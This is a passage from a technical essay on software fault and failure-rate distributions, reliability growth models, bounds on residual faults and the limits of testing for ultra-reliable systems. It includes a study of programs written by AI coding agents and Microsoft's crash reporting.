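All these programs were small. The Boeing team chose problems that would not take weeks to program, and each program had one author and a specification that never changed. Finding a 100,000-to-one spread in failure rates under these conditions makes Adams's spread among much larger IBM products easier to believe. The results on interaction between faults are harder to extend to large products. Fifteen faults form 105 pairs and a thousand form about 500,000, but in a large product most of those pairs consist of faults in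 parts of the code that have little to do with each other.

Repeating the rounds doesn't help much with the rarest faults either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that showing software is reliable enough for life-critical use takes an impractical amount of testing, even with reliability growth models. The North Carolina programs ran over 13 million inputs, and that many runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of exposing a fault that causes a failure once in a billion runs.

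### The same problem given to coding agents

In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave a reworded version of the radar-tracking problem to 27 programmers to see whether independently written programs fail independently, and found that they don't. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They asked for 69 programs, using five agent tools, 23 language models and three programming languages. They then ran each of the 48 programs that passed 200 acceptance tests on the same million random inputs.

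Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, though their failure rates could still be as high as three per million. Another 20 failed fewer than 1,000 times each. The remaining program failed 10,469 times, accounting for 56% of all failures. A program that bad had only about a 12% chance of passing the acceptance tests, so the tests had already removed most programs like it. Boeing's programs, by contrast, started with faults that appeared in every second or third execution.

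Nobody debugged the programs after the test, so the counts give a failure rate for each program, not for each fault. But the overlaps between programs come close to isolating one fault. The researchers counted the pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs, and their total is possible only if 16 of the 21 failing programs had the same 419 failures.

The most common mistake was in the specified check for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is far larger than the smallest circle containing them when the points form a long, flat triangle. This mistake appeared in all three languages and caused about one failure in 2,400 inputs.

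Some of the other failures count as failures only if the reference program is taken as correct. Two conditions involve an angle, and the specification doesn't make clear which of two equivalent methods to use to measure it. The two methods give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ in very close cases. Programs by one of Google's Gemini models used a different method from the reference program, so the test counted the differences as failures.

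Shared mistakes limit how much reliability improves when three programs vote and the majority wins. At least two of the 48 programs failed on the same input 3.7 times as often as they would have if failures were independent. Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs.

In Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026), Jones reran four of the programs with different inputs. Ron and colleagues had drawn every coordinate uniformly between −100 and 100, but Jones drew some or all of them from a triangular distribution, which concentrates the values around a peak and so puts the points closer together on average. For three of the programs, using this distribution for one coordinate roughly doubled the failure rate, and concentrating both coordinates around zero raised it to 3.9 times the original. Drawing a fresh set of uniform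 inputs changed the number of failures by only 10–20%, so chance can't explain the increase.

Jones writes that he knows of no published study showing that a different input distribution changes how often programs fail. The Boeing experiment with points near the equator did show this in 1984, but mainly for individual faults, because each program had one dominant fault that kept its overall failure rate steady. A change in inputs can raise or lower the failure rate, depending on the fault. Jones's fourth program, written in Python, failed less often when the points were closer together, so the uniform test gave too high a failure rate for it on such inputs and too low a rate for the other three.

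## What shape the distribution has, and why

Adams's table ends with faults that cause a failure once in 5,000 years, and the Boeing experiments were unlikely to reveal faults that cause fewer than one failure in 250,000 executions. To estimate how many rarer faults there are, researchers have to assume a shape for the distribution of failure rates and extend it beyond the data. They have proposed a power law, a geometric sequence and a log-normal distribution.

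The easiest way to compare these three patterns is to sort a program's faults into bands by failure rate, each band ten times lower than the one before, and count the faults in each. A geometric sequence puts the same number of faults in every band. Under a power law, the number grows by the same factor from each band to the next. Under a log-normal distribution, the growth slows, and the number peaks and then falls.

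### The power law and the geometric sequence

R. W. Phillips of IBM observed the power law, and Adams used it in his model. As Miller retells it, the number of faults with a given rate was proportional to an inverse power of that rate. If one ranks the faults from most to least frequent, the fault in place i has the rate

**λᵢ = λ₁ · i^(−η), with η greater than 1**

If η were 1 or less, the failure rates of an endless list of faults would add up to infinity. In Adams's table, the number of faults grows by a factor of 2.13 per class on average between the 1.58-year and the 158-year class, which gives an η of about 1.5. The second most frequent fault then has 35% of the rate of the first and the hundredth has 0.1%, but the hundred-and-first is only slightly rarer than the hundredth.

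In a geometric sequence, by contrast, each fault is rarer than the one before by the same proportion, however far down the list it is:

**λᵢ = λ₁ · d^(i−1), with d between 0 and 1**

This pattern produces the nearly straight line that Nagel and colleagues found on a logarithmic scale. Miller adds that G. E. Migneault of NASA used geometric rates to successfully predict when new faults would appear.

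Wagner and Fischer (2005), in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*, report the same pattern in several older projects of the communication networks department at Siemens, with d between 0.92 and 0.96. At those values, the rate falls tenfold over 28 to 56 faults. In programmer D's program at Boeing, where each fix cut the failure rate to about a third, the same drop took about two faults.

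Wagner and Fischer assume that d indicates how complex a system is, and suggest that it may depend on the number of branches in the code. Size alone could have much the same effect. Joining 13 to 27 programs like D's would produce a system with 28 to 56 faults in each tenfold band, although no part of it would be more complex than D's program.

Neither formula fits all of Adams's table. A geometric sequence would put 12.5% of the faults in each of the eight classes, but the actual shares range from 0.5% to 33%. The power law fits only up to the 158-year class, after which the growth factor falls from about 2.1 to 1.8, then 1.5, then 1.2.

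### Why multiplied probabilities lead to a log-normal

Mullen (1998), in *The lognormal distribution of software failure rates*, proposed that the logarithms of the rates follow the bell curve of the normal distribution. The number of faults per unit of rate is then

**ρ(λ) = N / (λσ√(2π)) · exp(−(ln λ − μ)² / (2σ²))**

where N is the number of faults, μ is the mean of the logarithms and σ is their standard deviation. Half the faults have rates above e^μ and half below.

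His reason is that a fault usually causes a failure only when several conditions hold at once. The fault in the supermarket till needs a gift card, a returned item and a voucher in the same sale. If 1 sale in 20 has a gift card, 1 in 50 a return and 1 in 100 a voucher, and the three are independent, all three occur together in 1 sale in 100,000. Other faults depend on other conditions, so their rates are products of other probabilities. The logarithm of each rate is the sum of the logarithms of its probabilities. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent random quantities is close to normally distributed, whatever their individual distributions, provided that none of them dominates the sum.

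Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, report that Mullen's curve fitted Adams's data better than Adams's own power law. Mullen's curve also fitted the reliability growth of the operating system made by the computer manufacturer Stratus.

The rare end of Adams's table shows why the log-normal fits better there. A log-normal with σ = 3 predicts that the growth factor between neighbouring classes shrinks by about 14% at each step, and over the last three steps of the table it shrinks by 14%, 15% and 22%. Among the frequent classes, though, the factor hardly changes, as a power law would predict. The log-normal also has an extra parameter that lets it follow a bend in the data, so it should fit somewhat better anyway.

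### A program as a branching tree

The central limit theorem needs many factors, and the till's fault has only three. Bishop and Bloomfield therefore worked out how rates would spread in a simple model of a program. The program is a tree in which every decision sends execution one of two ways. Between decisions lie *basic blocks*, which are stretches of code without branches. The model makes these assumptions:

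- Each fault is in a single block and is equally likely to be in any of them.
- A fault's failure rate is proportional to how often its block runs.
- Every run of a faulty block has the same probability f of causing a failure.

A fault's rate is then λ = f·X, where X is the execution rate of its block. If every decision split evenly, all blocks behind B decisions would run at the same rate, once in 2^B executions. Bishop and Bloomfield instead drew each branch's probability at random between 0 and 1 and simulated the execution rate many times. The distribution of rates was lopsided behind 5 decisions, and much wider and close to log-normal behind 20.

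The distribution's width, σ, can also be calculated directly. The natural logarithm of a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 1, so the logarithm of the product of B such numbers has a standard deviation of σ = √B. For blocks behind 20 decisions, σ is about 4.5, so a block one standard deviation above the median runs nearly 90 times as often as the median block.

Bishop and Bloomfield instead derived 0.84√B from the height of the peaks in their simulation. They appear to have multiplied by a constant when they should have divided by it. Dividing gives √B for their simulation too, so all the values of σ they predict from program size are about 16% too low.

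Real code often resembles beads on a string more than a single tree, because it branches, comes back together and goes on to the next task. σ then depends on the depth of each bead, and the formula becomes σ = √log₂(branches ÷ beads). With 100 beads, σ would be 3.2 for a program with 100,000 branches and 3.6 for one with a million. Because σ changes so little with size, very different products could have similar distributions, as Adams's nine did. But nobody has counted the beads in those products. A program with 100,000 branches could conceivably have anywhere from one to a thousand beads, which would put σ anywhere from 4.1 to 2.6, so a match with measured values supports the formula only weakly.

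Drawing the branch probabilities evenly between 0 and 1 is a guess, though some data suggest it is reasonable. Shape of Code reanalysed counts of how often each path ran in 5,405 methods (named units of code) from 25 Python programs. On average, the most common path through a method ran about four times as often as the next. In Bishop and Bloomfield's simulation, the busier side of a decision runs more than three times as often as the other in half of cases. The comparison is loose, because one path can include several decisions and the programs were running their own tests, not serving users.

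The same data show how unevenly whole methods run. About 62% of them were called fewer than 100 times, while 2.6% were called more than 10,000 times. If the counts are log-normal, these two figures imply a σ of 2.8. Two figures aren't enough to test whether the counts are log-normal, because a log-normal curve can pass through any two such points.

### Measuring the rates in a space agency program

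To test the model, Bishop and Bloomfield used a program of just over 10,000 lines, written for the European Space Agency, that calculates settings for antenna arrays. Its known faults are documented and can be put back one at a time. They ran the program on random inputs under two usage profiles and counted how often each block of code ran. They recorded a failure whenever a faulty version and the corrected version gave different outputs. The corrected version crashed on about 1% of the inputs, and they excluded those inputs.

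Changing the profile could make individual blocks run ten times more or less often, but the overall spread of execution rates stayed almost the same. The standard deviation of their logarithms was 2.5 under one profile and 2.4 under the other.

Bishop and Bloomfield compared the rates with a fitted log-normal curve using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two distributions. Their result of 93% means that if the rates came from the fitted log-normal, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 93% of the time. They write that 93% is the probability that the rates were log-normally distributed, but the test doesn't measure that. Other curves might pass the same test equally well.

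The result also overstates how well the curve fits, because the researchers tested the curve on the same rates they had fitted it to, and because the test assumes independent observations, whereas neighbouring blocks often run together. They note that the fit is surprisingly good, given that the measured peak was lopsided and too high and the extremes could be well off the curve. They attribute the peak to a central thread of code that runs once in every test. Loops also made some blocks run 10 to 100 times per test, which the tree model doesn't allow.

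They then measured 28 of the known faults to see whether faulty blocks run about as often as other blocks. The same kind of test gave 42%, so the difference was not significant. But with only 28 faults, the test could reject a match at their 90% confidence level only if the two distributions differed by at least about 23 percentage points at some execution rate.

The assumption that every run of a faulty block has the same chance of causing a failure was wrong, as the chance varied up to 100-fold between faults. The distribution can still be log-normal, because the chance of failure can be one more factor in the product, provided it is independent of the execution rate and varies much less. The variance of its logarithm was 0.69. Bishop and Bloomfield compare this with a *variance* of 2.4 for the execution rates, but they had earlier given 2.4 as the *standard deviation*, which would make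 the variance 5.8.

The 2.4 is probably a standard deviation, because they define the term before giving the value and use 2.4 to 2.5 in that sense again later. Elsewhere they give 2.2 without explaining the difference. Treating 2.4 as the variance weakens their own case, because differences in the chance of failure would then account for 22% of the combined variance. With a variance of 5.8 (2.4 squared), those differences account for only 11%.

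Finally, they multiplied the two distributions and compared the result with the faults' measured failure rates. The result matched the measurements well for rates between about one failure in 10,000 tests and one in every test. The experiment used only documented faults, which somebody had already found, so it provides little evidence about faults rare enough for everyone to have missed them.

### What a σ of 3 means for faults and failures

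Bishop and Bloomfield list the σ values from Mullen's fits: 2.56, 3.27, 3.44, 3.50 and 3.51 for IBM products, and 2.68 and 3.28 for two sets of Stratus data. Five of the seven are above 3. At σ = 3, a fault one standard deviation above the median causes failures 20 times as often as the median fault, and the failure rates of the middle 95% of faults span a factor of about 130,000.

To find how much of the failure rate the frequent faults carry, one weights each fault by its rate. For a log-normal, this moves the bell curve up by σ standard deviations without changing its width. The most frequent fraction q of the faults therefore carries the share

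**Φ(σ − z)**

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the point that a fraction q of a normal distribution exceeds. For the most frequent 1%, z is 2.33. With σ = 3 the share is Φ(0.67), or 75%.

| σ | Share of failures from the most frequent 1% of faults | From the most frequent 10% | From the rarer half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.56 (lowest IBM value) | 59% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 75% | 96% | 0.13% |
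| 3.51 (highest IBM value) | 88% | 99% | 0.02% |

These are averages for programs with very many faults. In a program with 200 faults, the top 1% is just two faults, so their share depends heavily on how extreme those two happen to be.

In Adams's table, the most frequent 1.6% of faults cause 58% of the failures. Under a log-normal distribution with σ = 3, they would cause 80%. Testing before release probably explains part of the gap. It removes mainly the most frequent faults, so rates that were log-normal when the programmers finished the code will no longer be exactly log-normal when customers get the product.

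### Can failure data tell the shapes apart?

Miller shows that the expected failure rate over time completely determines the rate distribution, so in principle somebody who knew the whole curve exactly could calculate the distribution from it. In practice there is usually only one debugging run of limited length, and very rare faults barely affect it. A thousand extra faults that each cause a failure once in a million months on average would add only 0.1 expected failures to the first 100 months.

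Miller combined several popular models into one family, in which the number of faults per unit of failure rate λ is proportional to λ^(α−1)·exp(−βλ). The power law is the case with β = 0 and α between −1 and 0. At α = 0, the rare faults are spread much like a geometric sequence. The program has a finite number of faults if α is above zero and an infinite number otherwise, but the failure data change gradually as α passes through zero. Miller warns that a model with infinitely many faults can fit the data from a finite program better than the correct model does, so a good fit doesn't show whether the number of faults is finite.

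Debugging the same program many times, as Boeing did, can measure the rate of each frequent fault as precisely as one likes, but only for that program. Miller points out that a single set of rates can't show whether the rates follow an exact rule or are random draws from some distribution.

We can't identify the shape from accurate forecasts either. Wagner and Fischer tested their geometric model against four others on five sets of failure data. All the models predicted poorly on one set with few failures. The geometric model's accuracy varied least from set to set, but one of the others usually did better. A later version, *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016), concludes that the comparison validates geometric rates as a reasonable assumption.

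A model's success at predicting failures is weak evidence that its assumptions about fault rates are right. In a field trial of Siemens telecommunications software, two models that assume equal rates came within 20% of the final number of failures slightly earlier than the geometric model did, even though the Boeing experiments had shown that rates are far from equal. Another competitor, the Musa–Okumoto model, is the α = 0 case of Miller's family. For rare faults it is nearly the same as a geometric sequence, so comparing the two models' predictions gives little indication of which is right.

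Miller (1991), in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, reprints a study with Ariela Sofer that shows how much a wrong shape matters. They simulated debugging runs with about 40 failures in 100 units of time, fitted different models to each run and forecast the number of failures in the next 25 units. They did this 400 times for each of 16 cases, three of which are shown here:

| True pattern of rates | True expected failures | Forecast assuming equal rates | Forecast from the Musa–Okumoto model | Forecast assuming a power law |
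|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.12 | 0.14 | 2.48 | 4.07 |
| Musa–Okumoto (nearly geometric for rare faults) | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.66 | 3.10 |
| Power law | 1.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.92 |

Each model forecasts well on average when its assumption is true. When the assumption is false, the forecast can be 34 times too high or 13 times too low, even though it extends only a quarter beyond the range of the data.

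The data help to choose between shapes this different. When Sofer and Miller used the best-fitting of the three models for the forecast in each run, the averages were 0.21, 1.71 and 1.87, all fairly close to the truth. But they call the comparison unfair because the true pattern was always one of the three models. None of their 16 cases was log-normal.

They conclude that nobody can justify relying on a single family of models, and suggest a method that assumes no particular shape. For any mix of rates, the expected failure rate falls, the fall slows, the slowing also slows, and so on. These conditions limit how the failure-rate curve can continue. Sofer and Miller fitted a curve that meets a few of them and calculated its highest and lowest possible continuations.

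The method was usually more accurate than a model with the wrong shape, but its bounds contained the true expected number of failures in only 6% to 40% of the runs, depending on the case. The two bounds coincided in about half of all runs. They only restrict how the fitted curve can continue, so they aren't confidence limits, and a curve fitted to 40 failures may already be wrong. Avoiding an assumption about the shape therefore doesn't make up for the lack of data on rare faults.

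### How different the tails are

The case for the log-normal is the strongest of the three, mainly because the structure of programs gives a reason to expect it. It could also explain why different researchers found different patterns. Near its peak, neighbouring tenfold bands contain similar numbers of faults, as in a geometric sequence. Among the more frequent faults, the numbers grow from band to band by a factor that changes slowly, which looks like a power law over a short range. The Boeing and IBM patterns could therefore both be parts of log-normal distributions. Because a log-normal can fit such different patterns, neither is strong evidence for it on its own.

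How much the choice of distribution matters depends on the question. A product with 100 faults in the average proportions of Adams's table would have 33 in the 5,000-year class. If the table is extended to rarer classes, the geometric sequence adds 33 faults in each new class. The power law multiplies the number of faults per class by 2.13 each time, while the log-normal, with σ = 3, multiplies it by a factor that shrinks by 14% per class.

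| Assumed shape of the tail | Faults in the next three classes | What they add to the present failure rate | One failure per site after 50,000 installation-years of use and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 86 | 0.3% | every 2,200 years |
| Geometric | 100 | 0.3% | every 1,700 years |
| Power law | 540 | 1% | every 150 years |

The last column includes all the even rarer classes and assumes that developers correctly fix every fault after its first failure. At the start, the product fails about once every 13 months at each site whichever shape is true, so a customer deciding whether to install it can ignore the shape. But the shape changes the estimated number of remaining faults by a factor of about six, and the estimated failure rate after long use by a factor of about 15.

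Early reports are little use for deciding between these tails. If nobody fixed any faults, the known classes would cause about 930 failures in 1,000 installation-years. The next three classes would add about 3 failures under the log-normal and about 10 under the power law. A fault that has caused a single failure could belong to any of the rare classes, so developers could not easily tell which reports came from those three.

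## How the tail slows reliability growth: a command and control system under test

Whatever shape the tail has, developers who keep testing and repairing a program eventually run into it. Littlewood and Strigini give an example from the testing of a command and control system. After every tenth failure, from the 40th to the 130th, they used a reliability growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure. The table shows most of their figures:

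| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 50 | 10,089 | 375.0 | 26.9 |
| 60 | 12,560 | 392.5 | 32.0 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490.4 | 41.9 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 120 | 56,485 | 896.4 | 63.0 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.5 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time rose almost 12-fold, but the mean time to failure rose less than 4-fold. At that rate, doubling the mean time to failure requires nearly four times the total test time.

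The mean times come from a model, but its final estimate of 1,054 units is close to the observed average of 1,078 units between the last 30 failures.

### Longer to find, and worth less

Littlewood and Strigini say reliability growth slows because frequent faults tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and removing them improves the program less.

As this test went on, faults took longer to find and each fix prevented fewer failures, and the two effects were about equally strong. Finding ten more faults took 3,709 units of testing after the 40th failure and 17,879 after the 120th, nearly five times as long. By the model's estimates, each of the earlier ten fixes prevented about one failure per 12,600 units on average, and each of the later ten about one per 60,000, or about a fifth as many. As a result, a unit of testing after the 120th failure reduced the failure rate by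 only about a 23rd as much as one after the 40th.

Miller (1988), in *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, reports a similar observation by Littlewood about the failure data behind the Musa–Okumoto model. The current time between failures was at best about a hundredth of the total test time, and for more reliable programs it could be less than a thousandth.

### The faults that do most harm after a given time

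In Miller's model, a fault with rate λ contributes λ·exp(−λt) to the expected failure rate after use t. After 100 months of use and repair, three faults might compare as follows:

| Fault causes one failure in | Chance that it is still there | Expected contribution, failures a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0.005% | 0.000005 |
| 100 months | 37% | 0.0037 |
| 1,000 months | 90% | 0.0009 |

The middle fault does the most harm because it has a fair chance of escaping notice, unlike the first, and still causes failures fairly often, unlike the last.

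The worst rate follows from calculus. The slope of λ·exp(−λt) as λ changes is (1 − λt)·exp(−λt), which is zero at λ = 1/t. At that rate the contribution is 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718, and no fault can contribute more. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), add this up over the N faults that a program has at the start:

**expected failure rate after use t ≤ N/(e·t)**

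The individual failure rates no longer appear in the formula, so someone who can estimate N, for example from the size of the program, can put an upper limit on the future failure rate without having seen any failures.

For the two programs with 1,110 faults each from the first section, the limit after 1,000 months is 0.41 failures a month. The program with equal rates reaches it exactly, because each of its faults causes a failure once in 1,000 months on average. The program with three classes of fault is well below it, at 0.047. After 100 months the limit is 4.1, which is useless because both programs started at 1.11.

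The limit is generally more pessimistic when the faults' failure rates are more widely spread. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that it is about four times too high if the faults are spread evenly over five bands of failure rate, each covering a tenfold range.

The limit also applies to an average over many possible test histories, so a single program can exceed it. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, give the example of a program with one fault that has the worst rate, 1/t. In 63% of cases the test has removed the fault and the failure rate is zero. In the other 37% the fault remains, and the failure rate is e times the limit.

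### A tighter limit for log-normal rates

If the rates are log-normal, as the structure of programs makes plausible, a lower limit applies. The expected failure rate is the integral of λ·ρ(λ)·exp(−λt) over all rates, where ρ(λ) is Mullen's formula for the number of faults per unit of rate. Multiplying by λ cancels the λ in the formula's denominator. That leaves N/(σ√(2π)) times a bell-shaped factor that is never greater than 1. Replacing the factor by 1 can only make the result too high, and the integral of exp(−λt) is 1/t, so:

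**expected failure rate after use t ≤ N/(√(2π)·σ·t)**

Bishop and Bloomfield reached the same result in their 2003 paper with a general theorem about integrals. A larger σ lowers the limit because it spreads the faults over a wider range of rates and leaves fewer near the harmful rate 1/t. The new limit is lower than the general limit when σ is above 1.084. At σ = 3 it is N/(7.5·t), a little over a third of the general limit.

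### How many faults were left in the command and control system?

The general limit also gives a minimum for N, the number of initial faults. If the failure rate is at most N/(e·t), then N is at least e·t times the failure rate. In the last row of the table, test time multiplied by the failure rate is 70.5, so the program must have started with at least about 190 faults. Developers had fixed 130, so at least about 60 remained. If the rates were log-normal with σ = 3, the minimum would rise to about 530 initial faults, with about 400 remaining.

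The first row suggests that the general minimum can be far too low. At the 40th failure, the same calculation gives at least 60 faults, but the test eventually revealed 130.

The minimum of 190 faults depends on the model's estimate of the failure rate. The average gap between the last 30 failures gives nearly the same minimum, but the gaps between the last ten averaged 1,788 units. If that is the true mean time to failure, the minimum is 113 faults, fewer than the developers had already found, and the calculation gives no information about how many were left. Ten failures are too few to determine which estimate is right, because the 95% range for the mean runs from about 1,050 to 3,700 units.

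The last column of the table also gives a rough picture of the distribution. Faults with rates near 1/t contribute most to the failure rate after time t, so that rate depends mainly on how many such faults the program had. Bishop and Bloomfield show that when faults are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, test time divided by mean time to failure equals the number of faults in a band whose highest rate is e times its lowest. A tenfold band holds 2.3 times as many. By this estimate, the program started with about 50 faults in the tenfold band around one failure in 6,380 units, and about 160 in the band around one failure in 74,364.

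Removing frequent faults first therefore explains only part of the slow progress. With a geometric sequence, every band would hold the same number of faults, and the mean time to failure would grow in proportion to test time. It grew more slowly because the program had about three times as many faults in the rarer band. In a program with a finite number of faults, N, the ratio of test time to mean time to failure can't keep rising for ever, because on average it can't exceed N/e. But the ratio was still rising at the 130th failure.

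### Checks against other programs

In 1996 Bishop and Bloomfield compared the general limit with four sets of failure data:

- *PODS*, a research project with three programs for the same task. The inputs were random and their distribution stayed the same, as the theory requires. The programs had 31 distinct faults between them. Most of the times to failure were longer than the minimum that the theory gives for N = 31, and the one that fell far short came from a faulty fix.
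- *SYS1* and *SS3*, two collections of failure data published by John Musa. The failure rates swung widely and sometimes exceeded the limit, but over the longer term they roughly followed it.
- *Tropico-R*, a telephone exchange in use at a growing number of sites. Its mean time to failure was sometimes more than ten times the minimum. It later fell when new exchanges came into service, probably because they used the software in new ways.

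SYS1 is probably the same command and control system, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence. Bishop and Bloomfield give it about 133 known faults and about 20 hours of test time, which matches Littlewood and Strigini's table if the table's times are in seconds.

These comparisons support the claim that the failure rate falls at least roughly in proportion to 1/t. They give weaker support for using the limit to make predictions, because Bishop and Bloomfield chose N with hindsight. For PODS they used the number of faults testing had found. For the others they assumed the true number was one and a half times the known number. If the true number were three times the known number, the minimum time to failure would be half as long, and the data would meet it more easily.

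Another version of the model, tried on Tropico-R, assumes a gamma distribution of rates and uses one measurement, the failure rate at the start of operation. That rate was about one failure a day, and the model predicted its decline to about one a year to within a factor of three.

The log-normal limit has been tested less. Bishop and Bloomfield compared it with a log-normal curve fitted to data from the Stratus operating system. Such a curve can't cross the limit, so the plot shows how close the limit comes to the curve in the long run but doesn't test whether the rates were log-normal.

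### When fixes add faults

Both limits assume that developers fix each fault correctly as soon as it causes a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that violations of this assumption matter less over time. If a fix at time s introduces a new fault, that fault's expected contribution at a later time t is at most 1/(e·(t − s)). Long after the fix, this limit is almost the same as the limit for the fault it replaced. If developers need several failures to diagnose each fault, the limit rises in proportion, so needing three failures per fault triples it.

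The argument works for old fixes but not for recent ones. Just after a fix, t − s is close to zero, so the limit on the new fault's contribution is very large. Suppose a fix after the 120th failure of the command and control system introduced a fault. By the 130th failure, that fault had undergone only 17,879 units of testing, so it could contribute up to one failure in 48,600 units. A fault present from the start could contribute at most one in 202,000. A recent fault can therefore contribute as much to the failure rate as four original ones, and if there were many recent faults, the program may have started with fewer than 190 faults.

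Repeated bad fixes can also stop reliability from improving. Littlewood and Strigini cite Adams for evidence that some large systems reach a point where the next fix is as likely to make the software worse as better. They add that nobody had seriously modelled the process of fixing faults, and that most growth models assumed perfect fixes or averaged out the effects of bad ones.

### What failure-free running can show

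For the most critical functions of civil aircraft, the usual requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10⁹) hours. This strict limit is reasonable given how much a fleet flies. Miller estimates that 1,000 aircraft fly at most 100 million hours in 30 years. At one failure per billion hours, a single system would have about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere in the fleet during that time, and each aircraft may have many such systems.

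Reaching this level by waiting for failures and fixing them would take far too long. By the general limit, a program with a single dangerous fault could need up to 370 million hours of use before its expected failure rate is low enough, which is over three times the fleet's lifetime. Butler and Finelli extended the straight lines from six of the Boeing programs to a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, assuming ten inputs a second. Finding just the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The times are this long even though a straight line implies geometric rates, under which reliability grows faster than it did in the command and control system.

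A supplier could instead stop changing the program and show that the final version runs without failing. Littlewood and Strigini ask what an observer should conclude from t₀ hours of this. If the observer starts out regarding all failure rates as equally likely, the chance of surviving a further t hours is

**t₀/(t₀ + t)**

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99% chance of getting through a ten-hour flight and a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. Its chance of lasting another billion hours is about one in a million. The observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure before giving it even odds of lasting a billion more.

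Littlewood and Strigini concede that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, since an observer usually knows something about how the developers worked. But prior knowledge helps only if it is already strong. In one of their examples, the program must have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. To reach 50% after the test, an observer must have put the chance at nearly 46% beforehand, so the test adds only four percentage points.

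Classical statistics gives a similar answer. Miller calculates that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a billion takes 4.6 billion tests without a failure. A program that only just meets the requirement would pass them all 1% of the time, so a program would need a much lower failure rate than required to have a good chance of passing.

### Faster computers and different doubts

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) return to their argument after about 20 years and find that it still holds. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B was allowed to fail at most once in every 10 million demands, or occasions on which it must act. For a newer reactor design proposed in Britain, the limit was once in a billion.

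They acknowledge that cheap computing has made long simulated tests feasible. If simulating a demand takes one second, 1,000 computers can run Miller's 4.6 billion tests in 53 days. The main doubts then concern the test equipment and the *oracle*, the method for deciding whether an output is right. If the oracle and the program are based on the same misunderstanding, more tests won't expose it.

They also reject the fixed limits that other writers have attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. What testing can establish depends on the system and the evidence available. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

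### Methods that don't wait for a failure

Random testing is limited because testers must wait for faults to cause failures at the rate they would in use. Directed testing, formal proof and simpler design avoid some of this wait.

In *directed testing*, testers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, as attackers do. The supermarket till's fault needs three particular features in the same sale. If the till has 20 such features, there are only 1,140 combinations of three, and a tester who tries them all will find the fault. But somebody must first list the right features, and a fault that depends on something nobody thought of stays as hidden as before.

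Directed tests also make it harder to estimate the failure rate in use. Miller points out that correcting for the choice of tests requires perfect knowledge of how often each input occurs in the field. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, partly avoids this requirement by adjusting the general limit for changes in how often each segment of code runs.

A *formal proof* uses logic to show that a program has a certain property for every input, so it covers rare faults as well as frequent ones. But a proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, a description that may be wrong. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no case where proofs already did. By 2011 the methods had improved,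 but nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false, so it was still hard to say how much confidence to place in a proof.

In Miller's example, a proof makes an observer 99% sure that a program is perfect, and the remaining 1% is the chance that it has a fault that causes a failure once in a million runs. After a million runs without a failure, this chance falls to 0.37%, and after ten million it is less than one in two million. Proof and testing work well together here, but only because the example fixes the fault's failure rate in advance. If the fault causes a failure once in 100 million runs, ten million failure-free runs lower the chance that it exists only from 1% to 0.9%. Yet if the fault existed, a fleet that made 100 million runs would fail once on average.

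*Simpler design* reduces N. Halving the number of faults halves the general limit, just as doubling the test time does. The gain is greatest if the program may have no dangerous faults. Bishop and Bloomfield report that in some safety systems only 3% to 10% of faults were dangerous, so a small program with ten faults might be expected to have less than one dangerous fault. If there is a 90% chance that it has none, its chance of avoiding a dangerous failure never falls below 90%, however long it runs. They admit that a figure like 90% is hard to justify.

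Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions in small, separate subsystems and, where possible, designing the surroundings so that no program has to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time took this approach and ruled out assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower risk had to get it from additional, separate safety mechanisms.

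## Crash reports from millions of Windows computers

Microsoft has collected billions of failure reports, compared with the 130 failures Littlewood and Strigini had, through Windows Error Reporting, a service that started in 1999 and ran on about a billion computers ten years later. On that scale, even a fault that few people encounter can produce enough reports to study. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes how the service works and how unevenly the reports are spread. People examine only a small part of the reports. Software sorts the rest, and its mistakes change the apparent distribution.

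### From a crash to a bucket

When a program crashes or stops responding, Windows asks the user for permission to send a report. The computer then makes a label, mainly from the program's name and version, the component that failed and the exact position in its code where the failure occurred. Reports with the same label go into the same *bucket*, which ideally contains every report caused by one fault and no others. In over 90% of cases the computer sends only the label, and Microsoft adds one to the bucket's count.

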